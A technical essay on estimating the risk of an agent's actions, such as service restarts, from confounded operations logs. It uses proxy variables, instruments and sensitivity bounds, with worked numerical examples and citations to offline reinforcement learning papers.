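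Bridge values can be negative because they are scores that compensate for the scan's errors, not risks. A robust service gets the robust score (−0.12) 80% of the time and the fragile score (0.53) 20% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.01, the failure rate of robust services. For fragile services the average is 0.2 × (−0.12) + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.40, which is their failure rate. The scores therefore match both failure rates on average, even though no one ever learns which services were fragile.

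### What the two readings must satisfy

*Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) states two independence conditions. Given the action and the hidden factor, the tag must carry no further information about the harm. Given the hidden factor, the scan must be unrelated to both the action and the tag. The tag may therefore influence the engineers, and the scan may be connected to the outcome. To apply these conditions, an analyst following *Proximal Causal Learning of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2023) sorts the recorded variables into ordinary common causes, action-side proxies like the tag, and outcome-side proxies like the scan.

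Completeness, the remaining condition, requires the readings to register every difference in the hidden factor that matters. More exactly, among cases with the same action, any function of the hidden factor that averages to zero at every value of the tag must be zero everywhere. Among restarted services, 97% of those tagged robust really are robust, compared with 69% of those tagged fragile. Because the two tags have different mixtures of robust and fragile services, scores that fit both rows of the table must also fit both kinds of service. If the mixtures were identical, the two rows would contain the same equation and many pairs of scores would fit.

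Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* that two independent proxies identify the effect if they meet a rank condition, which is the version of completeness for variables with finitely many values. This result doesn't require knowing how accurate the proxies are, and the equations above did not use the 80% figure. With only one proxy, their method can test whether the action has any effect but cannot measure it.

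But if the scan's accuracy is known, one reading is enough in this example. The scan labels 370 restarted services robust and 130 fragile. At 80% accuracy, only a mix of 450 robust and 50 fragile services would produce those counts on average. Applying the same arithmetic to the failures recovers the failure rates of 1% and 40%. A team that can measure the accuracy by auditing a sample of services might find this easier than looking for a second proxy.

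Proxy methods seem able to support at least some decisions that vary from case to case, although *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) holds that they yield only an average effect, so a policy that depends on context cannot be derived from them. In the restart example, averaging the scores over all services with a given tag gives a true restart risk of 8.8% for services tagged robust and 32.2% for those tagged fragile, compared with 2.1% and 13.0% in the logs. An agent that can see the tag could use the corrected numbers directly.

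### Successive observations as readings

When an agent acts repeatedly, the log may contain two readings of a hidden state without anyone planning for them, because the state persists and each observation carries some information about it. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, built on this idea to estimate, from the log of an operator who saw the hidden state, how a new policy would perform. In one of their examples, which involves traffic footage, tired drivers have more accidents and alert drivers tend to drive faster. A model without data on tiredness may therefore treat fast driving as safe.

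Their method computes a matrix for each step from the log:

P(Oₜ | aₜ, Oₜ₋₁)⁻¹ × P(Oₜ, oₜ₋₁ | aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₂)

A capital O stands for all possible observations at a step, and a small o for the one that occurred. Multiplying by the inverse matrix corresponds to solving the two equations in the restart example, and the other factor links each step to the one before. For each possible history, the method multiplies these matrices together and weights the product by the probability that the new policy would choose the actions in that history. It then sums over all histories.

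Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the result is exact if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and every matrix is invertible. With two observations and two hidden states, a previous observation that changes the odds of the current one under every action is enough. The condition fails when the hidden state is memoryless, as with bursts of traffic that only the engineer noticed.

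The tests used a simulated doctor whose mood and impression of the patient were hidden. A standard estimator, importance sampling, reweights logged outcomes by how much more or less often the new policy would take each action than the doctor did. In a typical run, its bias grew with the amount of confounding, and beyond a moderate level it ranked the new policy above the doctor's, which was actually better. The proxy estimate stayed accurate, but it used ten million simulated histories of only four steps each, far more data than most operations teams will have.

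### Choosing a policy as well as evaluating one

Overly favourable estimates become a problem again when the goal is to find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2022) combines proxies with the pessimism of conservative offline learning. It uses the current observation as the outcome-side reading and an earlier one as the action-side reading. The bridge functions for successive steps satisfy equations that run backwards from the end of an episode, much like those for ordinary value functions. The algorithm keeps every set of bridge functions that fits the log nearly as well as the best-fitting set, scores each policy by the lowest value any of these sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

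This margin surrounds a corrected estimate rather than the logged restart risk, so it narrows toward the true value as data accumulates. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall from the best policy that is proportional to H√(C/n), apart from factors for the complexity of the models. Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of logged episodes, and C measures how well the log covers the best policy, which is the only policy it has to cover. Four times as many episodes halve the bound.

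The proof assumes that, given the hidden state, the operator's action does not depend on the recorded observation. Many logs violate this assumption, which would require engineers to ignore the dashboard. Defining the hidden state to include the dashboard does not help, because there would then be more hidden states than dashboard readings and the rank condition would fail. The earlier reading can be the previous observation if the policy uses only the current one. For a policy that remembers the whole episode, Lu and colleagues use an observation from before the episode began, which may reveal little about the current state if the episode is long.

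Li, Han and colleagues (2025) relax the dashboard assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*. They let the operator act on both recorded and hidden facts, but at each step the log must contain an extra outcome-side proxy that the operator did not use. The previous observation and action together serve as the other proxy. They also provide a practical algorithm, which they say the earlier theoretical work lacked. Tennenholtz and colleagues had already reached a similar compromise with a model that separates recorded from hidden states and requires independent observations of the hidden part. Their model also needs smaller matrices, whose size depends only on the number of hidden states.

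### Combining several confounded logs

An agent often has to work somewhere that no single log describes. Liao and colleagues show how two confounded logs can each supply part of the answer. Suppose the result of a restart depends on traffic. At one company, services respond to restarts at each traffic level just as they will at the new site, but the traffic pattern is different. At another, the traffic pattern matches but the services respond differently. With w for traffic and s for the recorded state, the risk at the new site is

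P(harm | s, do(a)) = Σ_w P₁(harm | s, do(w), do(a)) × P₂(w | s)

where the subscripts mark the two companies. The restart must not affect the traffic, and someone has to know which parts of each log carry over.

The second factor can be read from the log, but the first is an effect of imposed actions, and confounding distorts it. Liao and colleagues recover it with instruments, which are recorded variables that shift the operator's action for reasons unrelated to the hidden confounder. Proxies are needed when w is instead a step between the action and the outcome, such as the number of clients that reconnect after a restart. The distribution of w then also depends on a confounded action, and another bridge function corrects for this. This part of the theory covers single decisions.

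For sequences, they use an instrument at each step and a recorded variable that neither the action nor the hidden confounder influences. They prove the two logs determine the average reward and average next state at the new site. To get a whole policy from these averages, they assume the next state follows a bell curve of known width around its average. Under these assumptions and some coverage conditions, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the size of the smaller log.

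The sequential version of their result relies on instruments, so it extends proxy methods less than it might appear to. The result also needs more outside knowledge than the restart calculation. Their simulations assume the required causal structure, so they cannot show how often two real companies' logs would fit together this way.

### Finding suitable proxies in agent logs

Outcome-side proxies are the harder kind to find in an operations log, because engineers look at most of what the log records. The best candidates are facts the engineers could not have used in their decisions. Li, Han and colleagues suggest variables that privacy rules keep from the decision maker, or that become available only after a treatment. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) describe laboratory results that arrive after the clinician has acted.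 A scan that runs the night after an incident would also qualify, provided the restart does not change its results.

Action-side proxies are more common, since anything that swayed the engineer without affecting the service can serve as one. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose extracting a doctor's mood and impressions from written notes, and incident chat might similarly reveal an engineer's worries about a service. But timing matters, because a note written after a failed restart reflects the failure as well as the earlier worry. A reason written to justify refusing an agent's request is also a poor outcome-side proxy, because it depends on the decision.

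When operators take several actions at once, the logged actions may themselves serve as proxies for a hidden factor. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) points out that if a hidden factor is the only reason the actions go together, each action can serve as an outcome-side proxy when estimating the effect of another. This condition might hold when engineers restart a service and also lower its traffic limit, but not if one action prompted the other.

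A team could also create a proxy by asking an uninvolved engineer to rate each service's risk from its design documents, without seeing what the original engineers did or how the incident ended. This takes far less work than recording everything the original engineers knew.

Even then, two-valued readings can separate only two kinds of service. Suppose some fragile services hold work in memory while others overload a database, and the two groups differ in how often they fail and how often they are restarted. With the services that are not fragile, there are then three hidden failure rates, which two scores generally cannot reproduce. Each reading would need at least three values.

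### When a reading breaks the rules

In the restart example, the risk estimate depends heavily on the independence conditions. If the scan copies the owners' tag for half the services but is still 80% accurate overall, the bridge calculation gives a restart risk of 9.4% instead of 20.5%, so the restart falls within the 10% limit. If the scan always copies the tag, the calculation gives 7.5%, the same as adjusting for one reading. Such copying is plausible because two fields in a service catalogue often come from the same form.

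Now suppose the readings are independent but the engineers consult the scan. They restart 92% of robust services that the scan labels robust and 82% of those it labels fragile. For fragile services the figures are 20% and 7.5%, so the overall restart rate for each type of service is unchanged. The calculation now gives 30.7%, which is too high. Swapping the roles of the two readings brings the answer back to 20.5%, because an action-side proxy is allowed to influence the action. An analyst who knows what the engineers looked at can therefore assign the roles correctly and get the right number from this log.

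A tag that affects the outcome makes the calculation err in the other direction. Suppose a "fragile" tag makes the system move some users away automatically before any restart, which halves the failure rate. The true risk of a restart falls to about 12.5%, but the calculation gives 9.5%. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) selects valid proxies from the data when some proxies affect the outcome or there are several hidden confounders, but the method relies on its own assumptions.

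In each of these cases the two equations still have a solution, so solving them gives no warning that a condition has failed.

### Weak readings and noisy answers

Even valid readings can be too inaccurate to give a useful estimate. With 1,000 cases and readings that are 80% accurate, the corrected restart risk has a standard error of about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points if the log recorded fragility directly and about 1 point for the misleading logged risk. If each reading is only 60% accurate, the conditions still hold and the exact answer is still 20.5%, but the bridge values become −0.77 and 1.18. The estimate is then a small difference between large numbers, each with its own sampling error. Its standard error is about 48 points, and matching the precision of the 80% readings would take about 69,000 cases.

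As the readings get weaker, the two rows of the table become more alike and the equations become near-singular, so small accidents in the counts produce large changes in the solution. Tennenholtz and colleagues searched for simulated settings where their method did not clearly beat importance sampling, and found one where strong confounding raised the variance of their method's estimates for this reason. Their method for sequences inverts a matrix at every step, so errors can also build up along a history.

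Liao and colleagues account for the problem in their guarantee with a constant L, between 0 and 1, that measures how informative the equations are. The part of their error bound that comes from the confounded log is proportional to 1/(L√K), where K is the number of episodes in that log. If L falls from 1 to 0.1, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many episodes.

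## The case for using chance differences between operators

Proxy methods need recorded signs of the hidden fact. A team without them may still have an instrument, which is a recorded variable that leads operators to choose differently for reasons unrelated to that fact. For example, if a rota assigns engineers to alerts at random and some engineers restart services more readily than others, the team can use the differences in their failure rates to estimate the effect of the additional restarts without knowing which services were fragile.

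Medical researchers have used travel time in this way. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes studies of whether newborn babies are less likely to die if their mothers give birth at a hospital with high-level intensive care. Mothers and physicians choose hospitals partly based on facts missing from the records, so a plain comparison of death rates is confounded. The researchers instead used the extra time a mother needed to reach a high-level unit rather than a low-level one. That extra time affects where she gives birth but should not otherwise affect the baby.

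### Two duty leads

Suppose the 1,000 restart alerts go at random to two duty leads, 500 each, and the log records which lead took each case. Both leads know which services are fragile. The cautious lead restarts 80% of the robust services and none of the fragile ones, while the bold lead restarts all the robust services and 20% of the fragile ones. With the same failure rates as before, the expected counts are these:

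| | Cautious lead | Bold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Robust services restarted | 200 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| Fragile services restarted | 0 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Restart rate | 40% | 60% |
| Failures in 500 cases | 29.5 | 42.5 |
| Failure rate | 5.9% | 8.5% |

If we ignore the leads' names, this log matches the original one. Restarted services fail 4.9% of the time and the others 9.5%, so restarting seems to lower the risk by 4.6 percentage points. Comparing the leads gives the opposite answer. Per 100 alerts, the bold lead makes 20 more restarts and has 2.6 more failures, which comes to 13 extra failures per 100 extra restarts. Statisticians call this calculation the Wald ratio:

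effect = (8.5% − 5.9%) / (60% − 40%) = 13 percentage points

The true effect is also 13 points, since the risk of failure is 20.5% with a restart and 7.5% without one. A safety model requires both risks as well as their difference, and the same method gives them. Failed restarts make up 4.5% of the bold lead's cases and 0.4% of the cautious lead's. Dividing that difference by the same 20 points gives a restart risk of 20.5%. Failures without a restart make up 4.0% of the bold lead's cases and 5.5% of the cautious lead's, and dividing that difference by 20 points gives a risk of 7.5% for leaving a service alone.

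The calculation relies on four conditions. Relevance means the leads restart at different rates. Independence means which lead takes a case is unrelated to whether the service is fragile. Exclusion means the lead affects the outcome only through the decision to restart. Monotonicity means the bold lead would restart every service that the cautious lead would. Analysts can confirm relevance from the log, and a truly random rota guarantees independence, but exclusion and monotonicity depend on what the leads do and know.

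With 1,000 cases, the estimated restart risk has a standard error of about 5.4 points, close to the 5.8 points from the proxy calculation with 80% accurate readings. The error grows as the leads' restart rates get closer. If the rates were 48% and 52%, the error would be about 27 points, and the team would need 25 times as many cases to bring it back to 5.4.

### When the leads agree about the dangerous cases

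Suppose the cautious lead still restarts 80% of robust services and the bold lead 100%, but both now restart the same 10% of fragile ones. The cautious lead then restarts 45% of all services and has a failure rate of 7.4%, while the bold lead restarts 55% and has a failure rate of 7.0%. The Wald ratio is −0.4 / 10 = −0.04, or −4 percentage points. Calculating the two failure risks separately gives 1% for restarting a service and 5% for leaving it alone.

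All four conditions hold in this log, and the true risks are still 20.5% and 7.5%. The ratio has changed because it measures the average effect only among cases where the instrument changes the action, which economists call the local average treatment effect. This average weights each kind of service by its share of the additional restarts. In the first log, half of the bold lead's additional restarts were of robust services, where a restart lowers the risk by 4 points, and half were of fragile ones, where it raises the risk by 30. The average is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 30 = 13 points. In the second log, all the additional restarts were of robust services, so the average is −4 points.

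For safety, this can be worse than using no instrument. The plain log contained some failed restarts of fragile services, which raised the logged risk to 4.9%. Both leads had the same number of these failures, so they cancel out when the instrument is used, and the estimated risk falls to 1%.

Competent operators will tend to produce logs like the second one, because they disagree about borderline cases and agree about the obviously dangerous ones, which matter most to a safety model. The log shows how often the two leads' decisions differ on average, but not whether the services they disagree about are fragile. The first log gives the right answer only because the bold lead restarted 50 fragile services, which caused 15 more failures than leaving them alone would have.

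The ratio can also fall outside the range of real effects if monotonicity fails, which happens easily when operators differ in skill. Suppose a junior lead restarts 60% of robust services and 20% of fragile ones, while a senior lead restarts every robust service and no fragile ones. Their restart rates are 40% and 50%, and their failure rates are 9.3% and 5.5%. The Wald ratio is −38 percentage points, although restarting never lowers any service's risk by more than 4 points. The senior lead has fewer failures mostly because they don't restart fragile services, but the calculation treats the whole improvement as an effect of the extra restarts. The implied restart risk is also −38%, which an analyst would notice is impossible. With a smaller difference in skill, sampling error could hide the problem.

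### Instruments for sequences of decisions

A planner has to know the effect of an action on all the cases it may face, so researchers who apply instruments to sequences add assumptions that remove the local problem. One way is to assume that an action has the same effect whatever the hidden fact is. Liao, Fu and colleagues do this by supposing that each state follows from the last according to

x′ = F(x, a) + e

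where x is the recorded state, a is the action, x′ is the next state and e is the hidden factor, drawn anew at each step from a bell curve centred on zero. The operator sees e before acting, so an ordinary regression of x′ on x and a gives the wrong F. But the instrument z is unrelated to e. Among all the steps with the same value of z, e therefore averages to zero, which leaves

E[F(x, a) | z] = E[x′ | z]

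The algorithm searches for a function F that satisfies this equation for every value of z, then uses F as a world model and plans backwards from the last step. Unlike the Wald ratio, the method can use continuous instruments, such as travel time. The instrument can also stay fixed for a whole history, as in Liao, Fu and colleagues' example of a doctor who prefers certain treatments. A duty lead who handles an incident from start to finish would be similar.

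The method provably finds a nearly optimal policy if the instrument is strong enough and F has a suitable form. But it needs sixteen times as much data if the paper's measure of the instrument's strength is halved, or if the number of steps is doubled.

The additive form of the equation fits restarts poorly because it requires fragility to raise the risk by the same amount whether or not anyone restarts the service. Fragility adds 39 points to the risk of a restart but only 5 to the risk of leaving the service alone. A team that applied an additive model to the second log would extend the 4-point benefit for robust services to fragile ones.

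The alternative is to let effects vary but assume that the instrument changes the operators' behaviour by the same amount for every value of the hidden fact. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, call this independent compliance. The first restart log satisfies it because the bold lead's restart rate is 20 points higher for both robust and fragile services. The second log does not, because the gaps are 20 points and zero. Nobody could discover this from the log, because calculating the two gaps requires knowing which services are fragile.

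Under this assumption, the method estimates a policy's value by reweighting the logged outcomes. With two actions and two leads, the weight for a policy that always restarts is

± 1 / (Δ × Θ)

where Δ is the gap between the leads' restart rates and Θ is the share of cases that the lead in question handled. The sign is positive for the bold lead's restarts and negative for the cautious lead's, and cases without a restart get no weight. In the first log, Δ is 0.2 and Θ is 0.5, so the weights are +10 and −10. The bold lead had 22.5 failed restarts and the cautious lead 2, which gives (22.5 − 2) × 10 / 1,000 = 20.5%, the true risk. In the second log the counts are 12.5 and 12 and the weights are ±20, so the same formula returns 1%.

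For a sequence, the weights multiply. After three such steps they reach ±1,000, and a handful of cases can decide the estimate. Fu and colleagues avoid this by applying the weight one step at a time:

V(s) = E[weight × (r + γ × V(s′)) | s]

V(s) is the policy's value from state s, r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. This equation holds only if the hidden factor is memoryless. The method could therefore handle bursts of traffic that only the engineers noticed, but not repeated restarts of a service that stays fragile. Sequential proxy methods instead need the hidden factor to persist.

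Fu and colleagues combine their estimates with pessimism, as Lu and colleagues do with proxies. The chosen policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT), where N is the number of histories and T is their length. One version of the method requires the log to cover only the situations that the best policy would reach. Every value of the instrument must be reasonably common. The guarantee also weakens with the square of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the leads, so halving that gap can require sixteen times as much data for the same guarantee.

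They tested the method on simulated kidney transplant patients. The instrument was the prescribed dose of a drug that prevents rejection, the action was the drug's concentration in the patient's blood, and the hidden factor was something like the quality of care. They generated 1,000 histories of 100 visits each and repeated the procedure 25 times. Policies learned with the instrument achieved higher rewards than the policy that had produced the log, and pessimism made them better and more consistent. Policies learned without the instrument did not outperform the logged policy, even with pessimism.

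This is good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, because the simulation satisfied them. The hidden factor was independent from visit to visit, the learner received the exact compliance gaps, and those gaps were 0.70 for both good and poor care. In a real clinic, a doctor who knew that a patient was getting poor care might prescribe a different dose, in which case the dose would no longer be a valid instrument.

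### Instruments for a different kind of confounding

Some well-known results on instruments in offline reinforcement learning don't concern hidden facts. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bias that arises even when the log is complete. To fit a value function directly, a learner needs the average value of the states that could follow an action, but the log contains only the state that did follow. Chance variation in that state enters both the input of the regression and its error term, and this correlation biases the result.

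Their remedy extends two-stage least squares, the standard method for using instruments. The first stage predicts the troublesome input from the instrument, and the second regresses the outcome on that prediction. In the restart example, the first stage would predict a restart rate of 40% or 60% from the lead's name, and the second would find the slope of the failure rate against the predicted restart rate, which is the Wald ratio. For value functions, the current state and action serve as the instrument, because the chance variation in the next state averages to zero once they are fixed. If operators had acted on hidden facts, however, the method would still converge to the averages in the log, which are wrong for a new policy.

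Chen and colleagues say clearly that they use the standard model without hidden confounders. The survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) is less careful and groups this line of work with methods that relax the assumption of no hidden confounding. The neural method in *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020), which Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, had already performed competitively at policy evaluation, but its use with external confounders was still a hope for future work.

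The comparison shows how hard the estimation can be even with an instrument that is valid by construction. Three of the six nonlinear instrument methods gave poor estimates on logs from three simple control tasks, produced by policies close to the one under evaluation. One of those three methods relied on a model of the next state that failed completely on a game whose state has 50 numbers. The best instrument method was about as accurate as fitted Q-evaluation. A team with a doubtful instrument and a complicated state should expect more trouble.

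Newer work has turned to imitation, which aims to copy an expert who acted on hidden facts. Bo and Ghassami list three such methods that use instruments and learn from fixed logs. The 2022 method by Swamy and colleagues doesn't model how hidden facts change over time, but the 2025 methods by Zeng and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues do. These methods could help an agent choose as a good engineer would, but copying the engineer's choices correctly doesn't show how often the actions the engineer avoided would have failed.

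### Candidate instruments in agent logs

Reviewer rotas are the most promising source, because many teams already have them and their logs usually record who approved an action. In the analysis, reviewers who judge an agent's proposals can take the place of the duty leads. But rotas are seldom random. Suppose a manager sends more of the delicate services to the cautious lead, so that 60% of that lead's cases are fragile, compared with 40% of the bold lead's. With the restart habits of the first log, the Wald ratio falls from 13 points to 0.8. If the manager assigned cases using only recorded facts, such as the service's name, an analyst could correct for this by comparing the leads within each group of similar services.

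Reviewers can also affect outcomes in ways other than approving or refusing. Suppose the bold lead watches every service closely and thereby prevents 15 of the 42.5 failures in the first log. The bold lead's failure rate drops by 3 points to 5.5%. Dividing by the 20-point gap in restart rates turns that drop into a 15-point error, and the Wald ratio becomes −2 points. Any such side effect distorts the estimate more when the leads' restart rates are closer together.

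A staged rollout gives a new version of an agent to some services before others. If the new version restarts services more readily, the order of the rollout could be the instrument. But cautious teams often start with the services they consider least risky, so the order isn't independent of the risk of failure. Even when the order is random, a new version usually changes several things. It might also diagnose problems better or move users away before restarting, so the analyst can't attribute a difference in failures to the restarts alone. A rollout that changed only how readily the agent restarts services would be much more useful and close to a deliberate experiment.

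Routing rules decide which of several language models handles a request, and the models may differ in how readily they restart services. If the router sends harder queries to larger models, its choice of model is a valid instrument only if the log contains everything the router used. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough. Overflow routing, where a request goes to a second model because the first is busy, looks more like chance, but models may be busiest during traffic peaks, when a restart is also more dangerous. And if the larger model writes better restart commands, the exclusion assumption fails no matter how requests are assigned.

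A change of default, such as switching an agent from asking for approval to acting autonomously, might alter many actions at once. Comparing the weeks before and after the switch would also pick up everything else that changed in that time, including new software and seasonal traffic. Switching the default for a random half of the services would solve that problem, but engineers who know that a service is fragile would still be likely to override the new default. The switch would then change the agent's behaviour mainly on robust services, as in the second log, and the estimate would make restarts look safe.

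Researchers have also used instruments in preference alignment, which trains language models on people's choices between possible responses. Frauen and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues (2024), who use an instrumental-variable framework to remove confounding during alignment. Frauen and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to see some responses than others, and that hidden confounding is a particular problem when responses or annotations are missing for reasons related to their content. To find out whether people prefer more cautious answers, a developer would need an instrument that changes how cautious the answers are and affects people's choices in no other way. Switching to a different model probably wouldn't qualify, because it would also change the answers' style and length.

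## The case for bounding the risk instead of estimating it

Proxies and instruments each give a single estimate of the true risk, which can be badly wrong without warning if one of their conditions fails. A more cautious team can calculate the range of risks consistent with the log, report it, and base decisions on the highest value. For example, an agent could restart a service only if that value is below the safety limit. This approach, which statisticians call partial identification, needs weaker assumptions than an exact estimate, and sometimes none, but the range may be too wide to support a decision.

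### Bounds that assume nothing

In the restart log, engineers restarted 500 of the 1,000 services, and 24.5 of those restarts failed. We don't know whether the other 500 would have survived a restart. If all of them would have survived, restarting every service would cause 24.5 failures, a risk of 2.45%. If all of them would have failed, it would cause 524.5 failures, or 52.45%. The true risk of 20.5% lies within this range, which we can calculate without assuming anything about fragility or the engineers. By the same reasoning, the risk of leaving every service alone is between 4.75% and 54.75%, and the true figure is 7.5%. The 2025 thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* credits bounds of this type to the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990.

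The width of each range equals the share of cases in which the operators did something else, so more data of the same kind won't narrow it. An action that operators take 99% of the time has a range one percentage point wide, which may be good enough to approve it. The range for a rare action covers nearly every possible value. Ranges for the difference between two actions are even wider. Here, restarting could be anywhere from 52.3 points safer than leaving the service alone to 47.7 points more dangerous. When operators have only two actions to choose from, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

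An instrument can narrow the bounds without the assumptions that an exact estimate requires. In the log where two duty leads restarted the same 10% of fragile services, the instrumental estimate of the restart risk was 1%. The cautious lead's cases alone are consistent with a risk between 2.4% and 57.4%, and the bold lead's with one between 2.5% and 47.5%. Because the rota gave both leads the same mix of services, the true risk must lie in both ranges, so between 2.5% and 47.5%. This range is still wide, but it contains the true risk of 20.5% and excludes the misleading estimate of 1%. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, cite an extension of this idea to sequences. They also warn that bounds based only on the rules of probability can be far more conservative than bounds that limit the strength of the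 confounding.

### A limit on how much the operators knew

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, sets such a limit. It assumes that hidden facts change the odds of the action by at most a factor Λ in either direction:

1/Λ ≤ [π(a | s, u) / (1 − π(a | s, u))] ÷ [π(a | s) / (1 − π(a | s))] ≤ Λ

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the operators take action a in state s, which an analyst can estimate from the log, and π(a | s, u) is that probability when they also know the hidden fact u. If Λ is 1, the hidden fact made no difference to their choices. The engineers restarted half of all services (odds of 1), 90% of robust ones (odds of 9) and 10% of fragile ones (odds of 1/9), so the restart log has a Λ of 9.

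To see how Λ limits the risk, suppose for a moment that we could see the hidden fact. We could then correct the logged risk by giving each restarted case the weight

W = π(a | s) / π(a | s, u)

Robust services are too common among the restarts and fragile ones too rare, so each robust service gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each fragile one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 4.5 failures among robust services and 20 among fragile ones then count as 102.5 failures in 500 restarts, which gives the true failure rate of 20.5%.

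Without the hidden fact, we can't calculate the weights, but Λ still restricts them. If the hidden fact multiplies the odds by θ, rearranging the definitions gives

W = π(a | s) + (1 − π(a | s)) / θ

Since θ lies between 1/Λ and Λ, the weight must lie between π(a | s) + (1 − π(a | s))/Λ and π(a | s) + Λ(1 − π(a | s)). The weights of the restarted cases must also average 1. The upper bound on the risk is the highest weighted failure rate possible with weights that meet both conditions. When failures are rare, we find this bound by giving every failure the largest allowed weight and reducing the weights of the successes to compensate. At Λ = 2 the weights run from 0.75 to 1.5, so the restart risk lies between 0.75 × 4.9% and 1.5 × 4.9%.

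| Λ | Allowed weights | Risk of restarting | Risk of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 3.7% to 7.4% | 7.1% to 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.67 to 2 | 3.3% to 9.8% | 6.3% to 19.0% |
| 9 | 0.56 to 5 | 2.7% to 24.5% | 5.3% to 47.5% |
| No limit | 0.5 or more | 2.45% to 52.45% | 4.75% to 54.75% |

At Λ = 9, the correct value, both ranges contain the true risks. The upper end for restarts is 4 points too high because the worst case treats every failed restart as one of a fragile service, when 4.5 of the 24.5 were of robust services. At Λ = 2 or 3, the range for restarts does not contain the true risk.

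An analyst who doesn't know Λ can instead report how large it must be to overturn a conclusion. The conclusion that restarts carry a risk under 10% holds until 4.9% × (1 + Λ)/2 reaches 10%, at a Λ of about 3.1. The conclusion that restarting is safer than leaving the service alone holds only up to a Λ of about 1.9, where the two ranges begin to overlap. Sampling error weakens both conclusions. Adding two standard errors to the logged restart risk lowers the first threshold from 3.1 to 1.9.

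Numbers from different sensitivity models aren't interchangeable. Paul Rosenbaum's older model limits the odds ratio between two cases with the same recorded state but different hidden facts, whereas Tan's compares each case with the average. The engineers' behavior therefore gives a ratio of 9 under Tan's model but 81 (9 ÷ 1/9) under Rosenbaum's.

### The E-value

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a simpler summary in 2017, the E-value, which researchers have since applied to logs of coding-agent sessions. It measures how strongly a hidden fact would have to be associated with both the action and the outcome to explain away an observed difference. For a ratio of logged risks RR greater than 1,

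E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. In the restart log, the risks are 4.9% and 9.5%, so the inverted ratio is 1.94 and the E-value is 3.3. A hidden fact could explain all of the apparent benefit of restarting if it were 3.3 times as common among restarted services as among the others and also made failure 3.3 times less likely. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

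Robustness easily meets this standard. It is nine times as common among the restarted services, and it makes a failed restart 40 times less likely. A reader can't learn this from the E-value, which is calculated from only the two logged risks. A high E-value means only a strong confounder could explain the result, and the reader still has to judge whether one exists. The standard E-value also concerns whether two risks differ at all, so a team with a fixed safety limit will learn more from the Λ at which an action crosses that limit.

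### Acting on the bad end of the range

In the restart log, the natural rule of choosing the action with the lowest upper bound on risk picks the more dangerous action, the restart, at every value of Λ. Both ranges widen as Λ grows, but the restart's upper bound stays below the upper bound for leaving the service alone. At Λ = 2, the bounds even permit the restart and forbid leaving the service alone. At Λ = 9, they forbid both, which at least accurately reflects how little the log can establish.

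The agent can usually also leave the decision to the engineers, and the log measures the risk of doing so directly. Their decisions led to 72 failures in 1,000 cases, or 7.2%. No hidden fact can bias this figure, because it comes from the same people making the same kind of choice. A cautious agent could take over only when the upper bound on the risk of its own action is below 7.2%, which in this log would require confidence that Λ is less than about 1.9. Otherwise it would pass the alert to an engineer, which is the right decision here because the engineers do better than either fixed action. The comparison becomes unreliable if the engineers leave, or if they get less careful once an agent handles most of the alerts.

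### Confounding at one step and at every step

For a sequence of actions, the range depends on how many of the operators' decisions the hidden facts influenced. Suppose an agent restarts ten services in turn, each robust or fragile independently of the others. At the logged risk of 4.9% per restart, the chance of at least one failure is 39.5%. With Λ = 2, the range is 38.7% to 41.1% if hidden facts influenced the logged choices at only one of the ten steps, and 31.2% to 53.4%, nearly ten times as wide, if they influenced the choices at every step.

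In 2020, Namkoong and colleagues extended Rosenbaum's model to sequences of decisions under the narrower assumption that hidden facts affect only one decision in each sequence. This could fit an incident in which an engineer uses private knowledge to decide whether to fail over to another site and then follows a written procedure, but it would not fit a long incident in which the engineer keeps watching a chat channel that the log doesn't include.

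Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step and consider a policy that runs forever. They ask for its average reward per step, which depends on how much time it spends in each state. Let w(s) be the share of time that the new policy spends in state s, divided by the share that the operators spent there. These ratios must satisfy a balance condition for every state k:

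E[πₑ(a | s) × w(s) / π(a | s, u) | s′ = k] = w(k)

The average is over logged steps that ended in state k, and πₑ is the new policy. If the operators' propensities were known, the equation would determine w and therefore the policy's value. Since Λ only restricts them, Kallus and Zhou search for the highest and lowest values that any allowed propensities could produce. They prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value in the range is consistent with the log and the assumptions. The estimated bounds converge to the sharp ones as the log grows.

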